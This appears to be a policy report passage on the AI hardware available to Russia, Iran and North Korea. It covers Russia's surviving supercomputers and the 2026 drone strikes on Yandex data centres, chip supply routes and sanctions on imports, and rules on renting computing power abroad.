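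The old machines are more useful for running a large model than for training one. Their peak speed understates their usefulness for inference, which often depends more on how much memory the chips have and how quickly they can read it. Most of the A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as a standard H100, though they read it at about 60% of the speed. Together, the five machines have 360 terabytes of accelerator memory, as much as 4,500 H100s.

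The total also leaves out MTS's supercomputer. It uses the same Nvidia servers as Christofari Neo, according to MTS AI's *We launched a supercomputer*, but at 294th on the 2021 list it would add little. Ordinary company servers could matter more. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's Alice assistant, told Forbes in September 2026 that his engineers had automated the switching of some servers from answering users' questions to training models as traffic falls each evening. CNews, which quotes the interview, does not say how many servers switch, but some of them may be additional to the three supercomputers.

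Russia has since added newer chips. HSE University, a state university in Moscow, lists H200s and H100s alongside A100s and V100s in its 51-node cluster, and it planned to open a second cluster, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026. A university has less reason than a reseller to list hardware it doesn't have, because its researchers use the machines. Bryanski writes in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, that Russia built its supercomputers for AI training before the war. This seems right for the largest machines. The H100s that came later probably went to many buyers in smaller lots, which makes it harder to train a big model but is much less of a problem for running one.

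### How age and lost support wear the stock down

Chervonenkis was 19th on the TOP500 in November 2021. It had fallen to 42nd on TOP500 by June 2024, to 79th a year later and to 101st by June 2026. The machine is as fast as it was, but other countries have built faster ones. The Moscow Times (2025) compared it with a new supercomputer in Iceland that belongs to Nebius, the company that Yandex's former Dutch parent became after selling its Russian business. The Nebius machine has a peak performance of 338 petaflops, or thousand trillion operations a second, against 29 for Chervonenkis. (The TOP500 measures high-precision arithmetic for scientific work, so these figures are far below the same machines' speeds on AI tasks.)

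Falling behind in this way hurts Yandex, which has to train models to compete with American and Chinese ones. It matters less to someone who already has a finished model, because an A100 works as well now as it did in 2021.

The hardware also fails as years of heat wear out solder joints, memory, fans and power supplies. No public figures show how many of the Russian accelerators have failed. If, hypothetically, 5% of the A100s failed beyond repair each year, about 3,500 of the original 4,568 would still work after five years, and it would take more than thirteen years to lose half of them. Operators can slow the decline by stripping dead servers for parts. A policy of waiting for the stock to wear out would therefore take many years to work.

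Sberbank depends more on Nvidia's support than Yandex does. Nvidia built both of Sberbank's Christofari machines as complete systems, and its customers normally rely on a service contract for replacement parts. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. Yandex designed its own servers, and in its 2021 announcement it described a cooling system that its engineers had developed for Chervonenkis and Galushkin. Those engineers can presumably repair most of a server themselves, apart from the accelerators and network equipment.

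Withholding software does less damage. A Russian engineer can download Nvidia's drivers through a foreign server, and recent versions still support the A100. In 2025 Nvidia ended support for the older V100, for all users, in new versions of CUDA, the software platform on which almost all AI programs for its chips depend. Christofari can keep using old versions, but less and less new AI software will work with them.

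### The drone strikes of October 2026

Drone strikes are a faster way to put these supercomputers out of action. Overnight into 8 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit an industrial site in Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. Yandex confirmed a fire and suspended its data centre there, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*. The building held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov.

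The drones may have been aimed at Sasta, the machine-tool plant on whose grounds the data centre stands. Britain sanctioned Sasta in 2024 for its role in Russia's defence sector. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which of the two was the target. The strikes that followed make it look unlikely that the data centre was hit by accident.

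On 9 October a drone attack disabled several modules at a Yandex data centre in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. Yandex had called the data centre its most powerful in Russia, but none of the three supercomputers was there. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports a design capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks. Yandex began building the site in 2022 and opened the first phase in December 2023, so any accelerators there either came from older sites or entered Russia during the embargo. Yandex has not disclosed what equipment the site held.

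The third site was in Vladimir, east of Moscow, and held Galushkin, the remaining supercomputer. Yandex shut the site down completely after a strike on 11 October. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) quotes Yandex warning its cloud customers that the remaining resources were "unstable" and that they should turn to other recovery plans.

Three days later drones hit Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo, on the Volga. The bank's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, said all its systems were running normally. Sberbank is still building the site and plans to finish it in 2027, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026), so any damage would affect future capacity rather than running systems. According to CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*, a state news agency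 reported in 2024 that the building would host Russia's biggest supercomputer. Sberbank's two working supercomputers are in and around Moscow, at sites the drones didn't hit that week.

The condition of the Yandex machines is still uncertain. After the first strike, the company said it could not confirm whether the equipment at Sasovo could be restored, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia by years* (2026) summarises a later account by the independent Russian outlet T-Invariant. T-Invariant claimed that Yandex's cooling system, which uses outside air, had drawn soot into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. It estimated that cleaning could take half a year and that replacing ruined A100s would take years.

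On 26 October Yandex contradicted this, saying that all three supercomputers had escaped damage and that it had already moved them to new sites, where they would soon start work. It gave no restart date, and Kommersant presented the statement as the company's claim.

T-Invariant's mechanism is plausible. Puzyrevskiy confirms in *Infrastructure updates*, a post he wrote as chief technology officer of Yandex's cloud business, that a newer data centre near Vladimir cools its racks with outdoor air all year round, and soot on a circuit board can cause a short. But the UA.News summary cites nobody who had examined the supercomputers. Yandex had access to them, though it also had customers and shareholders to reassure. Most of the hardware probably survived, since Yandex would have little reason to move wrecked servers to new buildings and promise to switch them on. Even so, a good number of the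 servers described as "undamaged" could need cleaning or repair. Outsiders cannot check the company's account until the machines are running again.

Yandex could move its three supercomputers because they are small. Together they have 472 servers and use about 1.2 megawatts, a fiftieth of Kaluga's planned capacity. According to CNews, a source told Forbes that the three machines are independent, so Yandex can install each one wherever it finds space and power. Yandex has not said where it moved them, so if they ran a stolen model, anyone who wanted to bomb them would first have to find them.

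Ordinary services recovered fairly quickly. The business daily Vedomosti (2026) reported that by 23 October engineers had restored access to about 90% of the customer data in Yandex's cloud. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said that Yandex had moved its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more sites, according to ServerNews (2026). Mediasat reports that rebuilding the damaged data centres, including buying new equipment, could take up to six months if there are no further attacks.

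Damaged accelerators would be harder to replace than damaged buildings. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that equipment still reaches Russia, but it is expensive and comes by indirect routes, and buyers must first find a seller who is "not afraid of sanctions". Of Russia's six largest supercomputers, T-Invariant considered only Sberbank's two relatively safe from drones, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Officials have since discussed air defences and underground data centres, and Vladimir Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

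### What Russian factories could make instead

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation, though the number no longer corresponds to any one part of a transistor. Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre process. Feldstein and Brauer's figure of 65 nanometres is roughly the best that Russian factories can do, and Mikron, the largest Russian chipmaker, has made most of its chips at 90 nanometres or above.

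Russia's published chipmaking targets seem contradictory. A draft government plan in 2022 set a target of 28 nanometres by 2030. In 2023 the industry ministry moved that target forward to 2027 and added one of 14 nanometres by 2030. It also set a 2026 target for 65 nanometres, a level that Mikron had claimed long before. Meanwhile, Russia's makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, had produced a machine for 350 nanometres and were working on one for 130. A roadmap from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod, which became public in 2025, put the arrival of a Russian machine for 28 nanometres between 2029 and 2032.

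Much of the contradiction arises because the dates refer to different things. The ministry's dates are for chip production with whatever equipment factories could get, including second-hand foreign machines, while the toolmakers' dates are for machines built in Russia. A plant can also make a few working 65-nanometre samples years before it can produce such chips in volume, and the ministry presumably meant volume. Since the embargo also covers chipmaking equipment, the toolmakers' later dates are the safer guide, though even those may be optimistic.

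Comparing Nvidia's old and new chips gives an idea of how much each step would help. Its largest 65-nanometre chip, from 2008, had 1.4 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion on a chip only about 40% larger. A Russian designer could arrange 1.4 billion transistors better for AI than Nvidia did in 2008, when it was making graphics cards for games, but no arrangement would make up for having so few.

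Meeting the ministry's 2030 target would not change this much. Russia would be able to make chips similar to the Nvidia V100s that Sberbank installed in 2019, which have about an eighth of the computing power of an H100. Even the V100 was made on a 12-nanometre process, slightly more advanced than the ministry hopes to reach by 2030. Russia would still have to import the fast memory these chips need. It could use large numbers of weak chips to compensate, but each calculation would take more electricity, and the chips would spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

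Russia can design more advanced chips than its factories can make. The company Graviton has started shipping an AI server with a Russian-designed main processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs*. The processor is probably the Baikal BE-S1000, which its designers planned for a 16-nanometre process at TSMC. It runs 500 megahertz slower than planned, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the design may have had to be adapted to another manufacturer's process. No Russian plant is close to making 16-nanometre chips, so that manufacturer is very likely foreign.

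The server's eight accelerators are also foreign. Its claimed performance works out to 3,340 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each accelerator, which matches Nvidia's published figure for the plug-in card versions of the H100 and H200.

### Whether China can supply Russia, and whether it wants to

Russia has no accelerators of its own, so it has looked to China. During Putin's visit there in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's main AI model. He did not say which ones, according to Reuters. The obvious candidates are Huawei's Ascend chips, which Reuters described as China's most advanced, though behind Nvidia's H200.

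Little seems to have come of it, and there was no public sign of a deal by the end of November. In October CNA described Sberbank as still in talks with Chinese chipmakers. Bryanski reported in November that Gref had discussed access to the most advanced Chinese chips in May, but that a person with knowledge of the discussions called them inconclusive. That description comes from one anonymous source, and "inconclusive" could mean a polite refusal, a disagreement over price or an offer of older chips.

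The usual explanation is that Huawei has no Ascend chips to spare. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, three of China's largest internet companies, were rushing to order them when Gref made his remarks. Huawei can make only a limited number because American controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the best equipment, and because fast memory is scarce in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, though actual production may have been quite different.

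Russia would need only around 2,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to match all five of its pre-war supercomputers, since each chip performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.79 of an H100. At the planned rate, Huawei would make that many in little more than a day. Even if it made only 200,000 a year, they would be 1% of its output. Supplying them would make some Chinese customers wait slightly longer, but the queue for chips cannot explain why Sberbank got none, if it did get none. The queue is a much better explanation of why China might not supply the tens of thousands of chips that Sberbank would need to train a frontier model.

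China's willingness to sell is harder to judge. It is already Russia's main supplier of imported electronics for defence and other sensitive sectors, so it has no general objection to selling technology there. But its own AI companies also want its best chips, because they are trying to catch up with American ones. Chinese banks have to consider secondary sanctions, and Sberbank is a particularly risky customer because the United States has blocked it from the American financial system since 2022. A smaller Russian buyer working through a Hong Kong trading company might find it easier to get the chips.

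American law adds a risk specific to these chips. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance presuming that Huawei had designed or made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D with American technology in breach of US export rules. If so, anyone who knowingly buys, sells or uses one without a licence, anywhere in the world, may also be breaking the rules. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. Sberbank has little left to lose from another American penalty, but a Shanghai bank that handles the payment or a data-centre company in a third country has much more to lose.

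If the chips arrived, Sberbank would still have to make its software work on them. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that Nvidia's hold on the industry through CUDA was an even greater problem than getting hardware. Gref, his boss, said in September that the difficulty of buying modern GPUs was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Vedyakhin may have been thinking of Chinese chips, for which CUDA would be the main obstacle.

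Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing CUDA code. The framework passes each operation to a library that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips. Huawei provides substitute libraries for its Ascend chips, so simple programs may need few changes. But some developers have written routines by hand to get more speed out of Nvidia hardware. Engineers must rewrite these for the Ascend, check that the model still gives the same answers, and work out why it runs slowly when spread over hundreds of chips. Inference is easier to move than training because it uses fewer kinds of operation and a fault usually spoils only a few answers, whereas a fault in training can halt thousands of chips at once.

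Russian companies appear to be at an early stage of using Chinese accelerators. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (November 2026) compared the accelerators, said that Russian firms were suffering from a real chip "hunger", and invited readers to a meeting about the accelerators on 3 December. No Russian company seems to have published results from training a large model on Chinese chips. Sberbank showed new versions of GigaChat in November but did not say that it had used any.

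Many Russian customers could use Chinese accelerators without solving the training problem. CNews interviewed large buyers and manufacturers between July and September 2026 and found that most buyers wanted balanced systems for running finished models, searching their own documents and operating AI agents, rather than the largest GPU clusters. They also wanted a supplier who would take responsibility for the whole system. A few Ascend servers with working software would satisfy such a customer, and supplying them would take a very small share of Huawei's production.

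## AI hardware in Iran and North Korea

Outsiders can count the chips in Russia's largest pre-war supercomputers, but they have no comparable data for Iran or North Korea. Most of the evidence for Iran comes from official promises, while most of the evidence for North Korea comes from journal articles in which the country's own scientists name a handful of graphics cards.

This section classifies claims by the evidence for them. A claim is observed if outsiders can check it against evidence such as a published paper, a satellite image or an invoice. It is officially announced if a government has made it and nobody has confirmed it, and inferred if an analyst has reasoned to it from other facts. Almost nothing about AI accelerators in Iran has been observed, and only a small amount of North Korean AI hardware has been.

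### Iran's GPU data centre and national AI platform

In November 2021 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI. Officials then drew up a roadmap to reach that goal by 2032, with $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained specialists, according to *Iran's AI Ambitions*, a 2025 study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

In December 2024, Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, announced that Iran would open its first GPU data centre by 2025. He also promised that within six months Iran would have a prototype of a "national AI operating system" to run AI programs on Iranian machines. He did not give the data centre's size or name its chips, and Data Center Dynamics noted that sanctions made it unclear which GPUs Iran could use. Iranian media expected the centre to open in early 2025, but in mid-April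 Recorded Future still described it as a plan, so it had probably missed that date.

In March 2025 Afshin unveiled a national AI platform, which more than 100 professors and researchers had developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Testing was to last until mid-year. Selected companies and experts would get access in the third quarter, a public trial would begin in September, and the full release would follow in about March 2026. Hossein Asadi, the university's representative, said the developers had used an open-source framework and that the platform would keep working even if Iran lost its internet connection.

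All of this comes from official announcements, which don't show how many accelerators Iran has. A platform that works without the internet needs some hardware inside the country, but a small platform could run on a few servers.

The evidence of Iranian work on software is firmer. Amirkabir University and the company Part AI run a public leaderboard that compares 25 open models on more than 40,000 samples in Persian. Part AI has also published six models, including a Persian version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Outsiders can download these models, which shows that Iranian developers have used some accelerators. But adapting a small open model can take as little as a few accelerators for a few days, and those accelerators could have been in another country.

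Afshin also said that Iran would start making its own chips through the Sahand National Project in the north-west of the country. Recorded Future found satellite images of a two-million-square-foot building under construction there beside a silica plant. The images show the building, but its connection to the chip project is an inference. The project's stated aim is to produce very pure silicon wafers, the blank discs on which chipmakers print circuits. Iran would still need a factory to print the circuits, and even Russia's factories are nowhere near making a modern accelerator.

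Iran is therefore likely to depend on imports, and China is the obvious source. The two countries signed a 25-year partnership in 2021, and a leaked version proposed joint pilot projects in AI. Chinese companies already sell Iran surveillance technology. Bayan Rayan, which Recorded Future describes as Iran's only server producer, won an award at a Chinese technology fair in November 2024. None of this is evidence that Chinese companies have sold Iran accelerators. The most direct claim of such sales still comes from Jason Cheng, the Shenzhen trader, who said his customers for Nvidia chips included Iranians but did not say which chips they bought.

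### Power cuts and air strikes

Iran was short of electricity before the war. The government closed schools and offices to save power in the winter of 2024–25 and again the following summer, when demand exceeded supply by more than 10,000 megawatts at peak times.

An eight-GPU server draws about ten kilowatts at full load, so a hundred of them would need between one and two megawatts with cooling. That is a tiny share of Iran's power shortfall, and a government can exempt one building from blackouts. Data Center Dynamics notes that Iran has long smuggled in computer equipment for Bitcoin mining and for government use. Iranian officials have blamed unlicensed miners for drawing more than a thousand megawatts. Mining machines cannot run AI models, because their chips perform only one kind of calculation, but their use in Iran shows that people there can import computing hardware in bulk and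 power it.

The electricity shortages would matter much more for training a frontier model, which takes tens or hundreds of megawatts for months. They also make an ordinary commercial data centre expensive to run, because its owner has to buy generators and batteries.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, when the national platform was supposed to be in testing. Iran cut most of its population off from the global internet during the fighting. It is unclear how much AI hardware that bombing and later strikes destroyed, partly because nobody outside the government knew what Iran had beforehand. It is also unclear how closely the platform kept to its timetable. The war has probably hurt the programme more by diverting money and staff than by destroying accelerators, but this is an inference from Iran's general situation, not from a count of machines.

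### How an Iranian railway company bought American electronics

Iran has imported banned goods through front companies for decades. A recent American prosecution describes the method in detail, though the case involved railway electronics rather than AI accelerators.

American officers arrested Bahram Ostovari at Los Angeles airport in July 2025. He ran a Tehran company that supplied signalling and communications systems to Iran's railways and metros. He also controlled or directed two companies in the United Arab Emirates, according to Kim, Burkhard and Albright's summary of the charges, *Iranian Engineering Company CEO Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics*. The details that follow are the prosecutors' account.

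When the Tehran company needed American parts, one of the Emirati companies ordered them and declared itself the end user. Many suppliers asked for this declaration in writing and received it. Employees in the Emirates then sent the goods on to Iran. In one case, a Massachusetts manufacturer shipped 75 power supply modules from Texas with an invoice that authorised export only to the declared destination and user. The Emirati company forwarded them to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas as "electrical spare parts".

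Some of the goods never passed through the United States. A Taiwanese manufacturer built 82 Intel Atom processors into industrial computers and shipped the computers from Taiwan to the United Arab Emirates. Atoms are small, slow processors that need an American licence for Iran but not for most other destinations, so an order from Dubai would not have looked suspicious.

American officials came close to discovering the scheme in 2020, when a BIS officer asked one of the Emirati companies what had happened to some microcontroller kits and radio amplifiers. The goods had reached Iran more than a year earlier, but Ostovari allegedly told an employee to answer only by email and to describe them as unsold evaluation samples. If BIS asked to see them, the employee was to say that the company lacked the space to store samples for more than six months. The alleged shipments continued until 2024.

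A front company using this scheme could more plausibly obtain a few accelerator servers from a reseller than hundreds from a manufacturer. The paperwork would be the same, including the false end-user statement, but Ostovari's companies bought cheap parts in small numbers. Advanced accelerators need a licence to go to the Emirates, and servers containing them cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia and its partners have also become much warier of unfamiliar buyers. Kim and colleagues suggest that Iranian military bodies could easily have used the same scheme, which seems right for drone parts but less certain for data-centre equipment.

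### The Nvidia cards in North Korean research papers

North Korean AI researchers publish some of their work in international journals and sometimes state what hardware they used. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, which is affiliated with the country's intelligence service, has collected these statements.

In its first study, published at the end of November 2025, a South Korean institute examined North Korea's AI research. The North Korean researchers came from the mathematics institute of the State Academy of Sciences and from a university of science, and worked on recognising faces, tracking several moving objects at once, synthesising speech and identifying accents. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) adds that the programs suited places with little electricity and data. Kim Min-jung, who wrote the study,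 warned that North Korea could use them for surveillance, disguising identities and deceiving the targets of its hackers.

Two English-language accounts of that study, Particle's *South Korean Report* and Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, say that the researchers used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700", a card Nvidia has never sold. The Institute's later work refers to the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, so someone almost certainly swapped two digits and others copied the error. Particle also names a "Pyongyang Lee University", apparently because a translator read part of the Korean word for "science" as the surname Lee.

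The second study, from June 2026, covers papers published between 2023 and 2026 by Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the university of science. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, gives the fullest account of the study. Kim Min-jung found that the researchers had used Nvidia's RTX 2070 and Tesla P100 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 for work on neural networks, speech synthesis and intonation recognition. She took the use of the Snapdragon, a smartphone processor, as a sign that North Korean researchers were beginning to test AI on small devices as well as on servers.

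A third paper from the Institute, dated 26 November 2026, also gave the number of cards used. It reported that a team at Kim Il Sung University used four Titan Xp cards for a 2022 paper and that the mathematics institute used one P100 for a 2025 paper (박, 2026, *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*, ZDNet Korea).

| Part | Kind of product | Released | Largest memory | Number known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
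| Tesla P100 | Data-centre accelerator | 2016 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Titan Xp | High-end graphics card | 2017 | 12 GB | 4 |
| GeForce RTX 2070 | Gaming card | 2018 | 8 GB | At least 1 |
| Snapdragon 820 | Smartphone processor | 2016 | None of its own | At least 1 |

The graphics cards in the table have 72 gigabytes of memory in total, counting a single RTX 2070, while one H100 has 80. A later section covers whether cards like these have enough memory to run a frontier model.

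Although it is a gaming card, the RTX 2070 is the most informative item because Nvidia released it ten months after the Security Council banned the supply of computer hardware to North Korea in December 2017. If the researchers used it in North Korea, someone must have brought it in after the ban. The P100 and the Titan Xp could have arrived before the UN ban, though American rules already restricted them.

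The cards named in North Korean papers may never have entered the country. North Korean scientists have worked with colleagues abroad, so a card named in a joint paper might belong to a laboratory in China. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) examines such collaboration in light of a 2016 Security Council resolution that prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. Kim Min-jung thinks the parts more likely reached North Korea through the second-hand market or third countries. That inference is reasonable, since a traveller could carry a used gaming card across the Chinese border in a bag.

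### What the papers leave out

A North Korean paper that names a P100 is good evidence that its authors used one, since they had no obvious reason to lie about using a nine-year-old chip. The papers therefore establish a minimum for North Korea's hardware, but they are poor evidence of whether it has anything better.

Scientists who publish abroad have reason not to name a new Nvidia chip, because doing so would reveal a sanctions violation. Military laboratories have even more reason for secrecy. On 29 October 2026, South Korea's intelligence service told members of parliament that North Korea had created a body to direct the development of military AI, according to *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"* (송, 2026). If such a body had a large number of H100s, it would probably not disclose them in a journal.

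On the other hand, the papers describe a great deal of effort to make programs small and light. That would be a strange priority for people with plenty of computing power, which suggests that civilian institutes really are short of it. A secret military cluster could exist alongside them, but the military would probably need some of the same people, and the way they use hardware would likely change. The papers are therefore weak evidence against a large secret cluster and almost no evidence against a small one.

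The Institute's studies describe laboratory research that could be used for reconnaissance, target tracking and the control of unmanned systems, but they do not show that the army uses the chips. Some commentary goes well beyond this evidence. In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a newspaper column from November 2026, Kim Sang-bae writes that North Korea reportedly uses older GPUs and mobile processors for all three purposes.

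North Korean claims about results need similar care. At a forum in May 2026, Choi Hyun-kyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, a South Korean state institute, described North Korean papers on subjects including weather forecasting and crop pests. One team claimed to have reduced forecasting errors by 20 to 30%, but Choi said such performance figures needed checking, according to 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026).

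### A chatbot that was probably foreign

In November 2026 North Korean television demonstrated "Fountain of Wisdom", the first AI chatbot the country has shown to the outside world by name. Kim Il Sung University developed it with a trading company. Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, described the model as homegrown, which matches the official account of a generative AI in "our style".

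According to 박, the Institute estimated that training a chatbot from scratch on four old graphics cards would take decades. The Institute thinks the developers more likely took a model that a foreign company had released and trained it further on Korean text. Analysts at 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, have also suggested that the developers used a model from a company such as Google or Alibaba.

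A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each piece of text in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion pieces of text, so its training took about 84 billion trillion operations. Four Titan Xps perform at most 48 trillion operations a second, so they would need 55 years at full speed, which they would never reach in practice. A much cruder model, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion pieces of text, would take them about five months at full speed, so the hardware rules out a good homemade chatbot but not a crude one.

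The Institute also treats the program's restrictions as evidence that the model is foreign. Fountain of Wisdom accepts only questions about science and technology, and a filter screens them before they reach the model. A foreign model's training data would have included South Korean web pages, and further training would not remove what it learned from them, so the authorities would have good reason to restrict it. The Institute acknowledges that they might also restrict a North Korean model. Its conclusion is an inference, but a strong one given the limits of the known hardware.

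If the conclusion is right, North Korea has already run someone else's model on its own machines, which is a small-scale version of what it would do with stolen weights. The Institute argues that sanctions focused on chips need rethinking because anyone can download an open model. That argument is only partly convincing, because the shortage of chips probably stopped North Korea from training its own model, and it would still limit how large a model North Korea could run and how many people could use it.

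North Korean hackers also run models on machines they control. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that the Kimsuky group had set up programs such as Ollama and GPT4All, which run open models without contacting an outside service, and was using AI to search stolen documents. Both programs work on an ordinary desktop computer, so their use is weak evidence of what hardware the group has. Some North Koreans also use foreign services, including ChatGPT, according to experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*.

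### How North Korea pays, and who buys for it

North Korea can afford modern accelerators. *US warns North Korea poses growing regional threat* (Shin, 2026) reported in March that the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment put the country's cyber thefts, including cryptocurrency, at about $2 billion over the previous year. The assessment also found that North Korea's foreign-currency earnings were the highest since the strict sanctions of 2018, because of recovering trade, arms sales to Russia and hacking. Workers abroad bring in more money. The UN's former Panel of Experts estimated that North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

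One per cent of the stolen $2 billion would have bought 20 B300 servers with eight GPUs each at the Chinese grey-market price of April 2026, or about six at the price Shenzhen traders quoted in November.

Turning stolen cryptocurrency into a server takes several steps. The hackers first move the coins through many accounts to hide where they came from. A broker, often Chinese, then exchanges them for ordinary money, which a front company uses to buy goods. In April 2023, American prosecutors charged a North Korean banker, Sim Hyon Sop, with using brokers to convert stolen cryptocurrency and buy goods through Hong Kong companies. The charges do not mention AI accelerators, but resellers in Hong Kong offer Nvidia servers to Russians, so a North Korean buyer would not need to build a new network.

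In a November 2025 study, Kim Min-jung suggested that the known Nvidia parts had come through a supply network centred on China, with help from shipping and financial channels in South-East Asia. This, too, is an inference, as no public source traces a particular card from a shop to Pyongyang.

Russia is a less likely supplier of accelerators, even though it owes North Korea a good deal for shells, missiles and soldiers. It has sent air-defence systems and electronic warfare equipment in return, according to an international monitoring team's May 2025 report, which Kim Sang-bae cites. But Russian companies are paying heavy markups for scarce accelerators, and Moscow can reward North Korea with things it makes at home. A Russian trading company could still act as a middleman for a Chinese seller.

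### What holds each country back

For Iran, money and people look like tighter limits than electricity or the embargo. Reports of its annual AI budget range from about $50 million to $100 million, against roughly $1.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates and $2 billion in Saudi Arabia. If the whole of the larger sum went on hardware, it would buy about 100 B300 servers at April's grey-market price, with nothing left for buildings or salaries. (The Revolutionary Guards have their own research money, and nobody outside knows how much of it goes on AI.)

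Iran has good universities, but many of their graduates leave. In a 2021 survey, half of Iranian start-up workers and 44% of graduates were planning to emigrate. The government has since offered doctoral students monthly grants of 15 million tomans to keep them. Recorded Future converts this to $3,564, but it seems to have used an old official exchange rate. At the rate implied by a budget figure in the same study, the grant is worth about $360.

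The embargo adds to both problems by raising the price of every server and making Iran less attractive to engineers who want to work on modern hardware. Iran's front companies are probably good enough for buying a handful of servers, but the embargo would become the main obstacle if Iran decided to buy thousands of accelerators, since a purchase of that size is hard to hide behind a trading company in Dubai.

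North Korea is much less short of money than Iran. Its thefts in a single year were worth at least twenty times Iran's reported AI budget. It also has capable people, although perhaps not many. Choi noted that a North Korean program won several international computer Go tournaments in the 1990s, and that its developers now appear to work in defence science. He judged North Korean researchers strong in mathematics and algorithms, and good at adapting foreign open-source models.

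North Korea has chronic electricity problems, which *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) lists among the country's structural limits, along with poor hardware and a lack of data caused by its closed national network. The electricity problems would rule out a large training centre. But Yandex's three supercomputers together used about 1.2 megawatts, and a state that keeps missile factories running could supply that much to a priority project. The lack of data would also matter much less for running a finished model than for training one.

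The remaining explanations for North Korea's lack of modern accelerators are the embargo and a lack of interest. North Korea may have tried to buy them and failed, because sellers fear American penalties and Chinese officials want to avoid embarrassment. Or it may have preferred to spend its money on missiles. AI appeals to the leadership largely as a cheap way to cause disproportionate harm, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), and hackers who can use foreign models have had little need for an expensive data centre. The old cards in the papers are consistent with either explanation. If the reason is lack of interest, stealing a frontier model would give North Korea a reason to start buying, and its lack of purchases so far would be a poor guide to how many servers it could get.

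## Renting computing power in other countries

A company that rents an accelerator uses it over the internet and never takes delivery of it. The company opens an account with a data-centre operator and uploads its files, and the operator's machine processes them and sends back the results. A customer in Moscow could use a machine in Almaty this way, with only data crossing the border.

Legislators wrote export law with physical shipments in mind. The American statute behind the EAR lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology, but a provider that rents out a machine sends the customer none of these. BIS therefore used to advise companies that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In July 2026, data centres in South-East Asia and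 the Middle East could still generally rent Chinese customers access to chips that required a licence to ship to China, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

Renting also leaves less evidence than importing. The Mumbai servers came to light through customs data, but renting a server creates no customs record. The provider and the customer's bank have records of the rental, but both usually keep them confidential. No public source documents Russia, Iran or North Korea renting a large AI cluster abroad, but this is only weak evidence that none of them has done so.

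### Which services the sanctions forbid

Sanctions fill part of the gap because they restrict services as well as goods. But they mainly bind the companies and citizens of whoever imposes them.

In June 2024 the US Treasury banned Americans from supplying IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. It also banned support and cloud services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban took effect that September. Its cloud provisions concern delivering that software over the internet, so they don't seem to cover renting out a bare accelerator on which the customer installs its own programs. Sanctions on individual companies matter more. An American provider cannot deal with Sberbank, or with any company in which Sberbank owns at least half, wherever that company is.

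The EU has dealt with rented computing power more directly. Its nineteenth package of sanctions, in October 2025, banned European companies from providing high-performance computing, including computing on GPUs, to the Russian government and Russian companies. The ban also covers access to platforms for training and running AI models, but it does not bind Kazakh or Malaysian providers.

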